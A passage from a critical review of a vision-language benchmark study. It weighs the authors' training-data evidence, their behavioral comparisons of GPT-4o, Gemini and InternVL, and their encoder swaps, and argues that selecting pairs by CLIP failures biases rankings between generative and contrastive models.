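A more direct argument comes from training data. Lin and colleagues identified 50 open models whose documented training data included COCO. They applied their selection method to COCO's training images and checked whether the texts used to train each model mentioned the selected object. For 49 of the 50 models, they had 95% confidence that the texts mentioned it in at most 5% of pairs. With a limit of 2%, this was true of 27 models. They infer from the 5% result that the selection would be unfamiliar to at least 89% of comparable models.

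This supports the paper's explanation that training texts describe the main subject of a picture and leave out the background. The 89% is less certain, because the calculation treats the models as independent, while many are different sizes of the same model and probably share training data. An object also isn't unfamiliar just because the text for one picture leaves it out, since the same training texts may mention books, for example, in describing thousands of other pictures. People who write captions tend to leave out small objects, so this test can't separate unfamiliarity from poor visibility either.

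Nobody outside the companies can run that check on GPT-4o or Gemini, so the researchers compared the models' behavior instead. Both models did significantly worse on the unfamiliar pairs, and their accuracy fell about as much as that of two InternVL models. But any sufficiently difficult set of questions would lower accuracy, whatever made it difficult.

The researchers also replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other image-text models, GroupViT and LiT. The accuracy of four generative models on the resulting COCO pairs changed by at most 2.2 points, so the difficulty isn't specific to CLIP. Image-text models may still all handle small objects poorly.

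The benchmark is still unsuitable for ranking generative models against contrastive ones. The hard set includes only pairs that CLIP fails on, so even a generative model with poor vision would look better than CLIP. The ranking among generative models may also be skewed, because some of them, including LLaVA-NeXT, use CLIP's image encoder and may have inherited its failures on these pairs. A fair comparison would need unusual objects chosen without either kind of model, for example by people.
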